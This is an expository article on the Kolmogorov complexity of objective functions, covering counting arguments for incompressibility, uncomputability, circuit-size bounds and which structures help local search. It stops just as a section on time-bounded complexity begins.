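# Kolmogorov complexity of objective functions: why random functions far outnumber structured ones, and what follows for real problems

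## Objective functions as tables, and the length of their shortest programs

An objective function assigns a value to every candidate solution of a problem, and optimisation is the search for a candidate whose value is as high, or as low, as possible. In drug design, for example, the candidates are mixtures of chemicals, and the value of a mixture is the patient's chance of recovery (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*). The Kolmogorov complexity of an objective function is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs all its values. Some functions have very short programs, but it can be proved by counting that almost every possible function has none appreciably shorter than a plain list of its values. The implications for real problems are much less clear, since their objective functions may look nothing like a random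 draw from the set of all functions.

Kolmogorov complexity comes from algorithmic information theory, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) places at the intersection of Alan Turing's work on computation and Claude Shannon's work on information. The measure applies to strings of bits, so we must first turn a function into a string.

### Functions as strings of bits

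Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of values. An objective function f assigns each member of X a value in Y. The table of f lists these values, following a fixed order of X. Real-valued objectives also fit this definition on a computer, which stores each value to finite precision.

Take the eight 3-bit strings as X, and 0 and 1 as the only values. Here are three functions on that set:

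| Input | 1 if the number of ones is odd | 1 only at 101 | Arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns, read downwards, are the strings 01101001, 00000100 and 11010001. Every 8-bit string is the table of exactly one function, so counting functions is the same as counting strings. Each of the eight places can hold 0 or 1, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible functions.

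There are |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y, where |X| is the number of members of X, and a table of one function takes about |X| log2|Y| bits. With 20-bit inputs and 1-bit values, a table has 1,048,576 bits, which is a small file, but the number of possible functions has 315,653 decimal digits.

### The shortest program

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer once it has a description of the one to imitate. Any general-purpose programming language is an example, given unlimited memory. Fix one universal machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and then halt:

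K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of 10,000 ones. A loop can print it, and only the loop's count grows with the length of the string. Here the count takes about 14 bits (log2 10,000, rounded up). No algorithm computes K(x) for every string x, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x).

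Three people arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff was after a theory of induction: Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. Andrei Kolmogorov, in 1965, wanted a measure of the information in a single object, and Gregory Chaitin, in 1966, a definition of randomness. Solomonoff was first by several years. His work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov cited it, according to Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*

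The original definition had a flaw that took a decade to repair. It let the machine see where its program ended, as though a blank followed the last bit, and that blank works as a third symbol which nobody has counted. In the mid-1970s Leonid Levin and Chaitin required programs to be self-delimiting: the machine reads the program one bit at a time and must halt having read exactly the last bit, with nothing outside the program to mark the end. It follows that no halting program is the beginning of another. Now suppose that coin tosses supply the bits. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^−L, and no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses, so

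the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all halting programs p is at most 1.

This is Kraft's inequality, and it limits the number of short programs. For strings of n bits, the difference between the two versions is small, at most on the order of log n according to Bédard. From here on, K means the self-delimiting version.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given y as input. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English translation of the 1965 paper, built the theory on conditional complexity and treated K(x) as the special case where nothing useful is supplied. For objective functions, the natural information to supply is the pair of sets X and Y. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the complexity of f as K(f|X,Y), written K(f) below.

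With X and Y in hand, a program can work out how long the table is. So it can always consist of a copying instruction followed by the table itself, which gives every function the upper bound

K(f) ≤ |X| log2|Y| + c,

with c the same for all functions. A function is compressible if it has a program appreciably shorter than that, and incompressible, or random, if it has not. "Random" describes the function and carries no claim about how anyone produced it.

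Grünwald and Vitányi instead define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) from x. On finite sets the two definitions agree up to a constant, because we can turn either kind of program into the other by adding a few fixed instructions. We can run a program that computes f(x) on every x in X to print the table, and we can look up f(x) in the output of a program that prints the table.

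Conditioning on X keeps irrelevant information out of the count. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the example of the exact number of molecules in a kilogram of water, which would take about 90 bits to specify. Rounding the number to five significant figures reduces this to about 20 bits and hardly changes the problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement. But conditioning can also hide information that does matter. If the permitted candidates are an irregular subset of all strings, as they are when a problem has many arbitrary constraints, then X may itself need a very long program, whose length K(f|X,Y) does not include. The same paper describes how to include this information by enlarging X to a simple set, such as all n-bit strings, and giving the forbidden points the worst possible value. The complexity of the constraints then becomes part of the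 complexity of f.

### What the choice of machine changes

K depends on the machine U, and a different programming language gives different numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a compiler, a fixed piece of code that makes U behave as V does. Such code exists because U can imitate V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then the compiler followed by p is a program for x on U. Its length is the length of p plus the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. This proves one half of the inequality, and exchanging U and V proves the other.

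So the theorem settles questions about growth. If the complexity of a family of functions stays constant on one machine as the inputs get longer, it stays bounded on all of them; if it doubles with each extra input bit, it does so on every machine, give or take a constant. But the theorem does not fix the complexity of one particular function. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows that for any string, however irregular, one can build a universal machine that behaves normally except that one very short program makes it print that string. The theorem does not rule out such machines, and the constant between two machines can be arbitrarily large, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) points out.

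Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant without an arbitrary choice of machine, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If he was right, the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes, but that of a 4-bit string is not defined at all. Likewise, it is pointless to ask which of the three 8-bit tables above is the most complex, because a difference of a few hundred bits between machines is far larger than the tables themselves, though it is negligible for a table of a million bits.

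### Two lengths with one name

"Description length" can mean the length of a function's table or the length of its shortest program, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion. The statement "most functions of a given description length are incompressible" is true when it refers to table length. All functions from X to Y have tables of the same length, N = |X| log2|Y| bits, however regular they are, and the statement means that most of these functions have no program appreciably shorter than N.

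The sentence becomes false if programs replace tables. Every function with a million-bit table and a 500-bit shortest program is compressible by definition.

It is easy to mistake irregularity in a function's shortest program for irregularity in the function. The shortest program is itself an incompressible string, or very nearly. If a much shorter program could print it, that program plus a fixed instruction to run the result would be a shorter program for the function. So the 500 bits have almost no redundancy and look like noise, even when the function they compute is perfectly regular.

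### Three functions compared

Let the inputs be all strings of n bits, so that supplying X amounts to supplying n.

The first function counts the ones in its input. Its program is a loop that is the same for every n, so K(f) is a constant. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* puts low-order polynomials, trigonometric functions and the energy function of a physical system in the same class.

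A needle function is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Like counting ones, it is a standard test case in the theory of search, and *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes it as particularly difficult. That survey defines the needle so that its value depends only on the number of ones in the input. The needle must therefore be at an extreme point such as 11…1, which a program can specify in a constant number of bits. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) uses the larger family that has one needle function for every point of the set. To specify a member of that family, a program needs a constant number of bits to identify the function as a needle and at most n more to give the position.

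At least half of the 2^n needle functions need programs of n bits or more. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−length over all halting programs cannot exceed 1. Each program of n − 1 bits or fewer contributes at least 2^−(n−1) to that sum, so there are at most 2^(n−1) such programs. Everitt and colleagues compare a needle at the first point, which needs only a program of constant length, with a needle at a point that needs n bits or more, to show that two functions with the same collection of values can differ in complexity.

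The third function is a typical table of 1-bit values, and its shortest program has about 2^n bits.

| Function on n-bit inputs | Length of table | Shortest program, given n | Table at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | 2^n log2(n+1) bits | a constant | about 4.6 million bits |
| Needle | 2^n bits | at most n bits plus a constant | 1,048,576 bits |
| Typical 1-bit table | 2^n bits | about 2^n bits | 1,048,576 bits |

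Going from 20-bit to 30-bit inputs adds at most ten bits to the program for a needle, but it lengthens the program for a typical table from a million bits to a billion. The choice of machine hardly matters when the differences are this large.

Whether a function counts as complex depends on what its description length is compared with. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* gives as its example of a high-complexity objective the number of positions in which the input differs from a fixed random n-bit string. Describing that function takes about n bits, which is large compared with a constant but tiny compared with the function's own table. Relative to all possible functions, this objective is about as compressible as a needle-in-a-haystack function.

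### Entropy and running time

Shannon's entropy is also a number of bits, and also has to do with compression, but it belongs to a source of messages and not to any single message. If a source emits message x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x),

which is, to within one bit, the smallest average length that any self-delimiting code for the messages can achieve. Suppose someone fills in a table of N bits by tossing a fair coin for each. The entropy of this source is N bits. One of its possible outputs is the function that is 0 everywhere, which is exactly as probable as any other and has a program of constant length. Entropy cannot tell it apart from the rest, because entropy is not about individual outputs. The discrepancy can go the other way too. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* considers a source with only two possible messages: its entropy is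 at most one bit, yet both messages can have as high a Kolmogorov complexity as one likes.

Bédard illustrates the practical difference with the first ten billion digits of π. The digits occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies saves nothing, and the message takes 40 billion bits at four bits a digit. A sender who uses a program instead can transmit a formula for π and the number of digits required.

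On average the two measures agree. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem that, for any computable distribution P, the expected value of K(x) is at least the entropy H(P) and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the complexity of the distribution. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) describes this as unsurprising for an ergodic source, meaning one whose probabilities show up as frequencies in a single long output. For a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other, Semenov and colleagues find that a long record of n tosses has, with high probability, a complexity close to 0.918n. A table for 20-bit inputs filled in with this coin would be slightly regular, compressing from 1,048,576 bits to about 963,000.

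K is the length of a program in bits, regardless of how long the program takes to run. An incompressible table is quick to print because its program just copies it out. A table with a short program can be impractical to produce because the program would take too long to finish. Kolmogorov called the omission of running time an important disadvantage of his definition and promised to return to it.

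Semenov and colleagues reconstruct the result he probably had in mind. Given any computable time limit, however generous, a procedure runs every program shorter than N bits up to that limit, crosses off each N-bit string that one of them prints, and takes the first remaining string in dictionary order. At least one string must remain, because there are fewer than 2^N such programs. No program shorter than N bits prints the chosen string within the limit. But the procedure is itself a short program that needs only the number N and a fixed set of instructions. If the string is read as the table of an objective function, with X and Y supplied, K(f) is therefore a constant, as low as for the function that counts ones. Within the time limit, however, the function is as incompressible as a random one.

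## Why almost all functions cannot be compressed

Most tables have no program much shorter than themselves because there are far more tables than short programs. The proof is short and only requires counting the bit strings of each length.

### The count

Let N be the length of the table in bits, so that there are 2^N functions from X to Y. Every program is a string of bits. There is one string of length 0 (the empty one), two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the number of strings shorter than N − k bits is

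1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−k−1) = 2^(N−k) − 1.

For given X and Y, each program prints at most one table. Fewer than 2^(N−k) functions can therefore have a program shorter than N − k bits. Dividing by the total of 2^N gives the result:

the fraction of functions with K(f) < N − k is less than 2^−k.

According to *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, at least half of all strings can be compressed by no more than one bit, and at least three quarters by no more than two. In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) takes k = 7, for which fewer than 1% of strings can be compressed by more than 7 bits.

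The bound does not depend on N, so fewer than one function in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, whether its table has a thousand bits or a billion. Shen turns this into a puzzle by asking why no one should buy a program advertised to compress every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. The program cannot work as advertised because there are fewer possible compressed files than originals. Two different originals would have to share a compressed version, and no decompressor could tell which to restore.

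Self-delimiting programs are bit strings too, so the same count covers them, but Kraft's inequality gives slightly more. As with the needle functions, it allows at most 2^(N−1) programs shorter than N bits, so at least half of all functions have a complexity of N or more. (The true share is above half, because the other functions need programs as well, and these use up part of the sum that Kraft's inequality limits.)

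Under the original definition, which does not require self-delimiting programs, the counting argument gives a weaker result. There are 2^N − 1 strings shorter than N bits, so the count guarantees only one string of length N with no shorter program. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) strengthens this result using the fact that many short programs print strings longer than N bits, which leaves fewer programs to print the strings of length N. A fixed fraction of the N-bit strings therefore has no shorter program.

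### Three sizes

For the 8-bit tables of the previous section, k = 3 gives 31 strings under 5 bits, so at most 31 of the 256 tables have a program that short. With self-delimiting programs, the limit is 16. These bounds hold on every machine, but they aren't useful for tables this small. In an ordinary programming language, no 4-bit program prints anything. Even the function that is 0 everywhere needs a program longer than its 8-bit table, so all 256 functions count as incompressible.

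Thomas English (2000) works out a case where the constant no longer matters in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*. The inputs are the 32-bit integers and each value has 32 bits, so N = 32 × 2^32 = 2^37 bits, or about 17 gigabytes. Compressing this table by more than one part in 1,024 means saving more than 2^27 bits. Fewer than one function in 2^(2^27) can be compressed that much, and 2^(2^27) has about 40 million decimal digits. A change of programming language that adds or removes a few hundred bits makes no visible difference.

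English adds that compressible functions are still numerous, though rare relative to the rest. For instance, 2^(2^36) of these functions have a table whose first half is all zeros, and each of those tables compresses to about half its length.

The third case is a function with 300-bit inputs and 1-bit values. Its table has 2^300 bits, or about 2 × 10^90. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that all the matter and energy in the observable universe could register about 10^90 bits. He calculates this capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of available quantum states, and gets the maximum by assuming that all matter is converted to radiation. A typical function of this size has no program significantly shorter than its table, so even compressed it would not fit in the observable universe.

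Lloyd's figure is only an order of magnitude, too rough to show whether a table for 300-bit inputs exceeds it. A table for 310-bit inputs is about a thousand times longer and clearly exceeds it. Lloyd also gives a provisional figure of 10^120 bits if gravity can store information, but a table for 400-bit inputs is longer than that. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers of 2001 was 10^21 bits, too few to store one table for 70-bit inputs.

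| Inputs and values | Length of table | Saving | Share of functions that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit, 1-bit | 8 bits | more than 3 bits | under 1 in 8 |
| 20-bit, 1-bit | 2^20 bits | more than 1/1,024 | under 1 in 2^1,024 |
| 32-bit, 32-bit | 2^37 bits | more than 1/1,024 | under 1 in 2^(2^27) |
| 300-bit, 1-bit | 2^300 bits | more than 1/1,024 | under 1 in 2^(2^290) |

These are proportions of a set of functions, so treating one as the probability that a particular problem has a random objective requires a further assumption.

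### Other machines, approximate programs and infinite domains

The choice of machine affects which functions are compressible but not the bound on how many are. As Shen puts it, we can give some strings short descriptions only by taking those descriptions away from other strings. Trying several machines helps little. If we can choose the best of a million programming languages for each function, the share of functions we can shorten by more than k bits is still less than a million times 2^−k, which is under 2^−100 for k = 120. The bound would fail if we could invent a language after seeing the function and build the function's table into it. The invariance theorem covers this case, because the compiler for such a language is as long as the table.

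A similar count applies to programs that only have to get most values right. For any table of N 1-bit values, at most 2^(0.971N) tables agree with it in at least 60% of places, where 0.971 is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands on one side 40% of the time. Fewer than 2^(0.02N) programs are shorter than 2% of the table, so their outputs match at least 60% of the values in fewer than 2^(0.991N) of the 2^N possible tables. With 20-bit inputs, that is less than one function in 2^9,000. Almost every function therefore needs a program of more than 20,000 bits to get 60% of its values right, while guessing gets about 50%.

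If X is the set of natural numbers, an infinite domain, and the values are 0 and 1, a function is an infinite sequence of bits. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many sequences, so most sequences, in the sense of cardinality, have no program that computes them. To speak of a fraction of the sequences, we must choose a measure. The natural candidate is the one given by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

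The finite result also holds under this measure. A string u is defective if K(u) < |u| − c, where |u| is its length. The probability that the sequence begins with u is 2^−|u|, which for a defective string is less than 2^−c × 2^−K(u). By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities of all defective beginnings add up to at most 2^−c. So with probability 1 there is some c for which the first n bits have complexity at least n − c, for every n. Shen proves that the sequences with this property are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones, which lie outside every set an algorithm can cover with intervals of arbitrarily small total length.

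The self-delimiting definition matters here because, under the original definition, every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings whose complexity is at most n − log n plus a constant, where n is the length of the beginning. No sequence therefore stays incompressible at every length.

The answer depends on the measure. If the coin lands on one side twice as often as on the other, the first n bits of almost every sequence have complexity about 0.918n, so almost every sequence is compressible. Neither measure is wrong, but "most functions" has no meaning on an infinite set until we choose a measure. On a finite set, counting every function once is at least a definite convention.

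There is no uniform distribution over functions on a continuous interval to start from. Sampling each function on a grid gives a finite table of values, but the result then depends on which functions we admit. Suppose that each value has 32 bits and that the functions vary so slowly that neighbouring entries differ by at most one unit in the last place. Each entry after the first then has at most three possible values and needs only log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so all of these functions can be compressed by a factor of about 20.

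The counting argument also applies within this smaller set. Of any M functions, fewer than one in 2^k have a program shorter than log2 M − k bits. So all slowly varying functions are highly compressible compared with the 32-bit table, but almost none can be compressed far below 1.58 bits per entry, and whether a function is typical depends on the set it is compared with.

### Proofs from incompressibility

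The counting argument also supports a technique for proving that almost all functions have a given property, called the incompressibility method. The proof assumes that an incompressible function lacks the property, then shows that a program shorter than the function's complexity could compute it. This is a contradiction, so every incompressible function has the property. Almost all functions therefore have it, because almost all functions are incompressible.

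An incompressible table of N one-bit values cannot contain a run of zeros much longer than 2 log2 N bits. A program could leave out a run of length r and record where it begins and how long it is, which would save r bits but add about 2 log2 N bits plus a constant. If r were larger than that total, the program would be shorter than the table. With 20-bit inputs, the limit is about 40 bits plus the constant. Shen sets as an exercise the proof that the longest run in an incompressible string also grows at least in proportion to log N.

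Another of Shen's examples concerns square matrices of bits, which we can read as objective functions of two arguments. Let each argument have n possible values, so that the table is an n × n matrix with n² bits. Its rank is the number of columns needed to build all the others by addition modulo 2. A low rank would be a useful regularity, since a few columns would then determine the whole function. Suppose that the rank is at most n/2. A program could then consist of

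- the numbers of n/2 columns that generate the others, about n log2 n bits at most;
- the contents of those columns, n²/2 bits;
- for each of the other n/2 columns, n/2 bits to say which of the chosen columns to add, n²/4 bits in all.

The total is about 0.75n² bits, which is too few to describe an incompressible matrix once n is large. So almost every such function has a rank above n/2.

The method also gives lower bounds on running time. A single-tape Turing machine carries only a fixed number of bits each time its head crosses from one cell to the next. To copy an incompressible string of n bits to a place n cells away, the head must cross each cell in between a number of times proportional to n, so the machine needs on the order of n² steps.

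Shen remarks that the combinatorial examples are restatements of counting arguments, and that direct counting gives sharper bounds. The restatement helps in finding the proof, because one can look for the regularity that a counterexample would have. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that the older proofs usually had to deal with all inputs of a given length, while the newer ones work with a single incompressible input, although nobody can write that input down and prove that it is incompressible.

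### No test for randomness

K is uncomputable, and the proof again relies on the existence of incompressible tables. Suppose some algorithm computed K(f) for every f. A program given X and Y could then go through the tables in dictionary order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first with complexity at least N, which exists because at least half of the tables qualify. The program consists of the supposed algorithm and a few fixed instructions, so its length is the same for all X and Y. When N exceeds that length, the program prints a table that no program shorter than N can print. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

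Shen compares the proof to Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest natural number that cannot be defined in twelve English words. That description is itself twelve words long, so it appears to define the number after all.

The obstacle is that some programs never halt. Semenov and colleagues' procedure, described above, finds a table that is incompressible within a time limit, and it can finish because it abandons every program that reaches the limit. Without a limit, a short program that is still running might eventually print the table. We can run all programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest one that has printed the table so far. Its length eventually reaches K(f), but in general we cannot know when it has. We can therefore prove that a function is compressible by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one does not prove that the function is incompressible.

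Chaitin's theorem severely limits our ability to prove that a particular function is complex. We treat a formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, as an algorithm that lists theorems, and we assume that all of them are true. A program can search this list for a theorem of the form "K(f) > L", for the given X and Y, and print the function f in that theorem. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number L, which takes at most about 2 log2 L bits, so it is shorter than L bits if L is large enough. If the search succeeded, the program would print a function that has no program of L bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. The system therefore proves no statement of this form about any function when L is above a certain threshold.

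Shen roughly estimates that the threshold for arithmetic and set theory is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of machine. Suppose you toss a coin a million times and write down the results. Fewer than one string in 2^900,000 of that length has a complexity below 100,000 bits, so yours is almost certainly more complex than that, but neither system contains a proof that it is.

A table of N bits is incompressible only if its complexity is close to N. No table's complexity can be proved to exceed the system's threshold, so the system can prove incompressibility only for tables up to about that many bits long, and there are finitely many of those. The count is still an ordinary theorem, because it establishes how many functions are incompressible without identifying one.

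*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* examines what a formal system can prove when we add axioms of the form "this string is incompressible". The answer depends heavily on the strings chosen. For each length n, there is a special incompressible string whose axiom is enough to prove every true universal statement of complexity up to about n, where a universal statement is of the kind that a single checkable counterexample would refute. Other choices achieve very little. For any statement the system cannot prove, we can add axioms for as many incompressible strings of every length as the system can prove exist, and still leave the statement unprovable.

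### Shannon's count of circuits

A similar difficulty arises with circuit size, which is computable, so uncomputability does not fully explain why complex functions are hard to identify. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, and its size is the number of gates. Any function with n-bit inputs and 1-bit values has such a circuit. To find the smallest, we can try all circuits in order of size and compare each one's outputs with the function's table of values. This search always finishes, because circuits have no loops and so cannot run forever.

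Claude Shannon took up the problem of designing the best circuit for a given task in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), and showed by counting that most functions need enormous ones. In the version for gates, there are 16 possible gates with two inputs, so 4 bits specify the type of each gate. Its two inputs come from the n input bits or from other gates. If there are S gates, each of these choices takes log2(n + S) bits, and the whole circuit takes

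S × (4 + 2 log2(n + S)) bits.

For n = 20 and S = 30,000 this comes to about 1,012,000 bits, while the table has 1,048,576. Circuits of up to 30,000 gates therefore compute fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions on 20-bit inputs. The gates of one circuit can be listed in many orders, and a count that allows for this raises the bound to about 2^n/n, or some 52,000 gates for n = 20. More precisely, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, for any ε > 0 at least a fraction 1 − ε of the functions need 2^n/n gates, less a lower-order term. *Bounds on the realizations of zero-nonzero patterns and sign conditions of polynomials* (2024) notes that every function has a circuit of size at most a constant times 2^n/n. The number of gates a typical function needs is therefore within a constant factor of the maximum, just as a typical table is nearly as complex as any table can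 be.

A circuit is also a description of its function, so a function with a small circuit has a short program, but a function with a short program may still need a large circuit. For example, a short program can go through all circuits of up to 30,000 gates, cross off the tables they compute, and print the first table left over. The Kolmogorov complexity of that table's function is a small constant, but any circuit for the function needs more than 30,000 gates. The program is short, but no physical computer could finish running it because there are too many circuits to examine.

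That function is therefore not explicit in the complexity theorist's sense, which requires it to be at least in NP, meaning that whenever its value is 1, there is a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. The known lower bounds on circuit size for explicit functions are tiny. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) describes identifying specific functions with high circuit complexity as a major open problem, and gate elimination as the most successful technique for unrestricted circuits. Gate elimination fixes the inputs one at a time and shows that each step makes several gates redundant. If every step removes at least three gates, a circuit with n inputs must have at least about 3n gates.

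Lower bounds on circuit size rose from 2.5n to 3n, then after more than thirty years to slightly above 3n, then to 3.1n, and most recently to 4n − O(log n), proved by Mishra and Santhanam. This history comes from *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026), which also proves a bound of about 2.43n for 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form has a solution. For 100-bit inputs, the record bound is fewer than 400 gates, while a typical function needs about 10^28. Nobody has yet identified an explicit function in NP that needs even 10n gates, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026).

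## What counts as a structured function

A function is structured if it has regularities that a search or prediction method could use. For example, good solutions may lie close to other good solutions, the function may have few peaks, or its value may stay the same when parts of the input are swapped. People who solve optimisation problems hope for regularities like these and seldom measure structure by program length. Some functions with short programs have no regularity that any practical method could find, and some functions that barely compress are very easy to search.

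### Slopes, peaks and symmetry

Smoothness and peaks only make sense once we have a neighbourhood, a rule for which candidates are next to each other. Two n-bit strings are usually neighbours if they differ in one bit. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, define the maximum steepness of a function as the largest difference in value between two neighbours. They define a local minimum as a point with a lower value than all its neighbours, and note that a function on n-bit strings can have up to 2^(n−1) of them.

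The parity function is 1 when the number of ones in its input is odd and 0 when it is even. Flipping any bit changes the value from one extreme to the other, so every string with an even number of ones is a local minimum. Yet the function's program has constant length, and rearranging the bits of an input never changes the value. Predicting that neighbours have similar values will therefore fail every time, but someone who knows about the symmetry can fill in the whole table from n + 1 values, one for each possible number of ones.

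Symmetry of this kind always makes a function highly compressible. With 20-bit inputs and 32-bit values, the 21 values take 672 bits, while the full table takes 33.5 million. Bounded steepness also guarantees some compression, but much less. A Gray code lists all n-bit strings so that each differs from the one before in a single bit. If the function's values at neighbouring strings differ by at most one unit in the last place, each entry in that order needs only about 1.58 bits, as for the slowly varying functions of the previous section. Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, study functions with bounded steepness and prove that a fairly simple search method beats random sampling on them.

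A function with few peaks can still be hard to optimize. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) describes landscapes with a single peak that a population cannot reach in polynomial time if it always moves uphill, one mutation at a time. Researchers have proposed other measures of difficulty, such as how strongly the parts of the input interact, or how well a candidate's value correlates with its distance from the best solution. *The program is still there* (2026) points out that these measures are descriptive and have known counterexamples.

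### When it pays to search nearby

Local search looks for improvements among the neighbours of the current solution. A condition weaker than bounded slope explains much of its success. Wallace and Aleti (2020), in *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, call this condition neighbours' similar fitness, where fitness is the value of the objective function. A solution's neighbours must be more likely than arbitrary candidates to have values close to its own, and this advantage must shrink as the difference in value grows.

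Objective functions that add up many terms usually meet the condition. Suppose a problem has 100 true-or-false variables and many constraints, each involving three variables, and the objective is the number of violated constraints. Each variable appears in about 3% of the constraints, so changing one variable leaves about 97% of the terms unchanged. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, a standard move replaces two links of the tour and keeps the rest.

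Similar values are not enough, however, because the neighbours of a good solution might nearly all be slightly worse. Wallace and Aleti add two assumptions:

- The number of solutions falls steadily from the most common value to the best one.
- Neighbourhoods are not skewed. Among neighbours whose value differs from the current one by a given amount, better ones are as frequent as they are among all candidates that differ by that amount.

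They then prove that when a solution's value is more than halfway from the most common value to the best, a neighbour is more likely to improve on it than a random candidate is. Values become rarer towards the optimum, so among candidates whose values differ from the current one by a given amount, the share that are better shrinks as that amount grows. Most neighbours differ only slightly in value, so a larger share of them are better.

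In their small worked example, 2 of 22 solutions have the top value, so a random pick finds one of them with probability 9%. A random neighbour of a second-best solution is one of them with probability 13%. A good enough starting point is not hard to find. In a 12-city tour problem, 6.3% of tours qualified, so random sampling needs about 16 tries. The theorem covers only the next step from there, but *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (Wallace, 2021) extends the argument to sequences of steps.

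This kind of structure depends on both the function and the neighbourhood. If a short program scrambles the input labels, neighbours no longer have similar values, but the function's Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most the length of that program plus a constant.

### A smooth function full of noise

Suppose a function maps 20-bit inputs to 32-bit values. The first five bits of each value give the number of ones in the input, and the other 27 are random. Changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the value, because the random bits can never outweigh a difference in the first five. So we can start at any input, try flipping each bit once, keep the flips that raise the value, and reach the maximum at 11…1 after evaluating only 21 of about a million possible inputs.

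However, the table contains 27 × 2^20 random bits, so the shortest program is about 84% as long as the table. With 64-bit values and the same five meaningful bits, the program is 92% as long, and adding more random bits to each value brings the figure as close to 100% as we like.

The number of bits saved is a better guide here than the ratio, which is misleading. The regularity saves 5 × 2^20 bits, and fewer than one function in 2^(5,000,000) can be compressed that much. More generally, suppose a short program can test for a property that only one function in 2^d has. Another program can use this test to list all the tables with the property, then print the one at a given position. The position takes N − d bits, where N is the length of the table, so every function with the property can be compressed by about d bits. Any regularity that is rare and easy to state therefore lowers K(f), however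 much noise surrounds it.

### Short programs that are hard to find

The converse fails, since a function can have a very short program but no usable regularity. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Kamaludin Dingle and Marcus Hutter give the example of a function that counts the positions where an n-bit string differs from the first n binary digits of π. Its program has constant length because a formula generates the digits, but the best solution looks random.

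Only the solution looks patternless, though. Flipping any bit changes the distance by exactly one, so n + 1 evaluations find the target, whether it consists of digits of π or random bits.

Search is harder if the table itself consists of the digits of π, so that f(x) is digit number x. Neighbouring values then appear unrelated, and hill climbing is no better than guessing. Someone who suspects π could still confirm it from 30 values, since the chance of a coincidence is about one in a billion. Only a method that tries this particular program can use the regularity.

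A secret key can make a function's short program impractical to find by trial. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a random-number generator in the software library Jax that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. We can treat this as an objective function whose value at x is the encryption of x. With a 128-bit key, the program consists of the key and the cipher's fixed code, however long the function's table of values is.

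Cryptographers call a generator pseudo-random if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. A standard construction gives the same guarantee against methods that choose which values to look at, as search methods do. Trying all 2^128 keys would expose the regularity but would take far too long. The guarantee depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

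Fortnow (2026) proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that, among models that can compute their probabilities efficiently, the one that best fits the output of a pseudo-random generator is close to the uniform distribution. A learner with limited time can therefore do little better than treat the output as coin tosses.

### Limits on time

The obvious remedy is to limit running time. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x in at most t steps, where t may depend on the length of x. The limit excludes short but very slow programs, such as the one that produces Semenov and colleagues' table.

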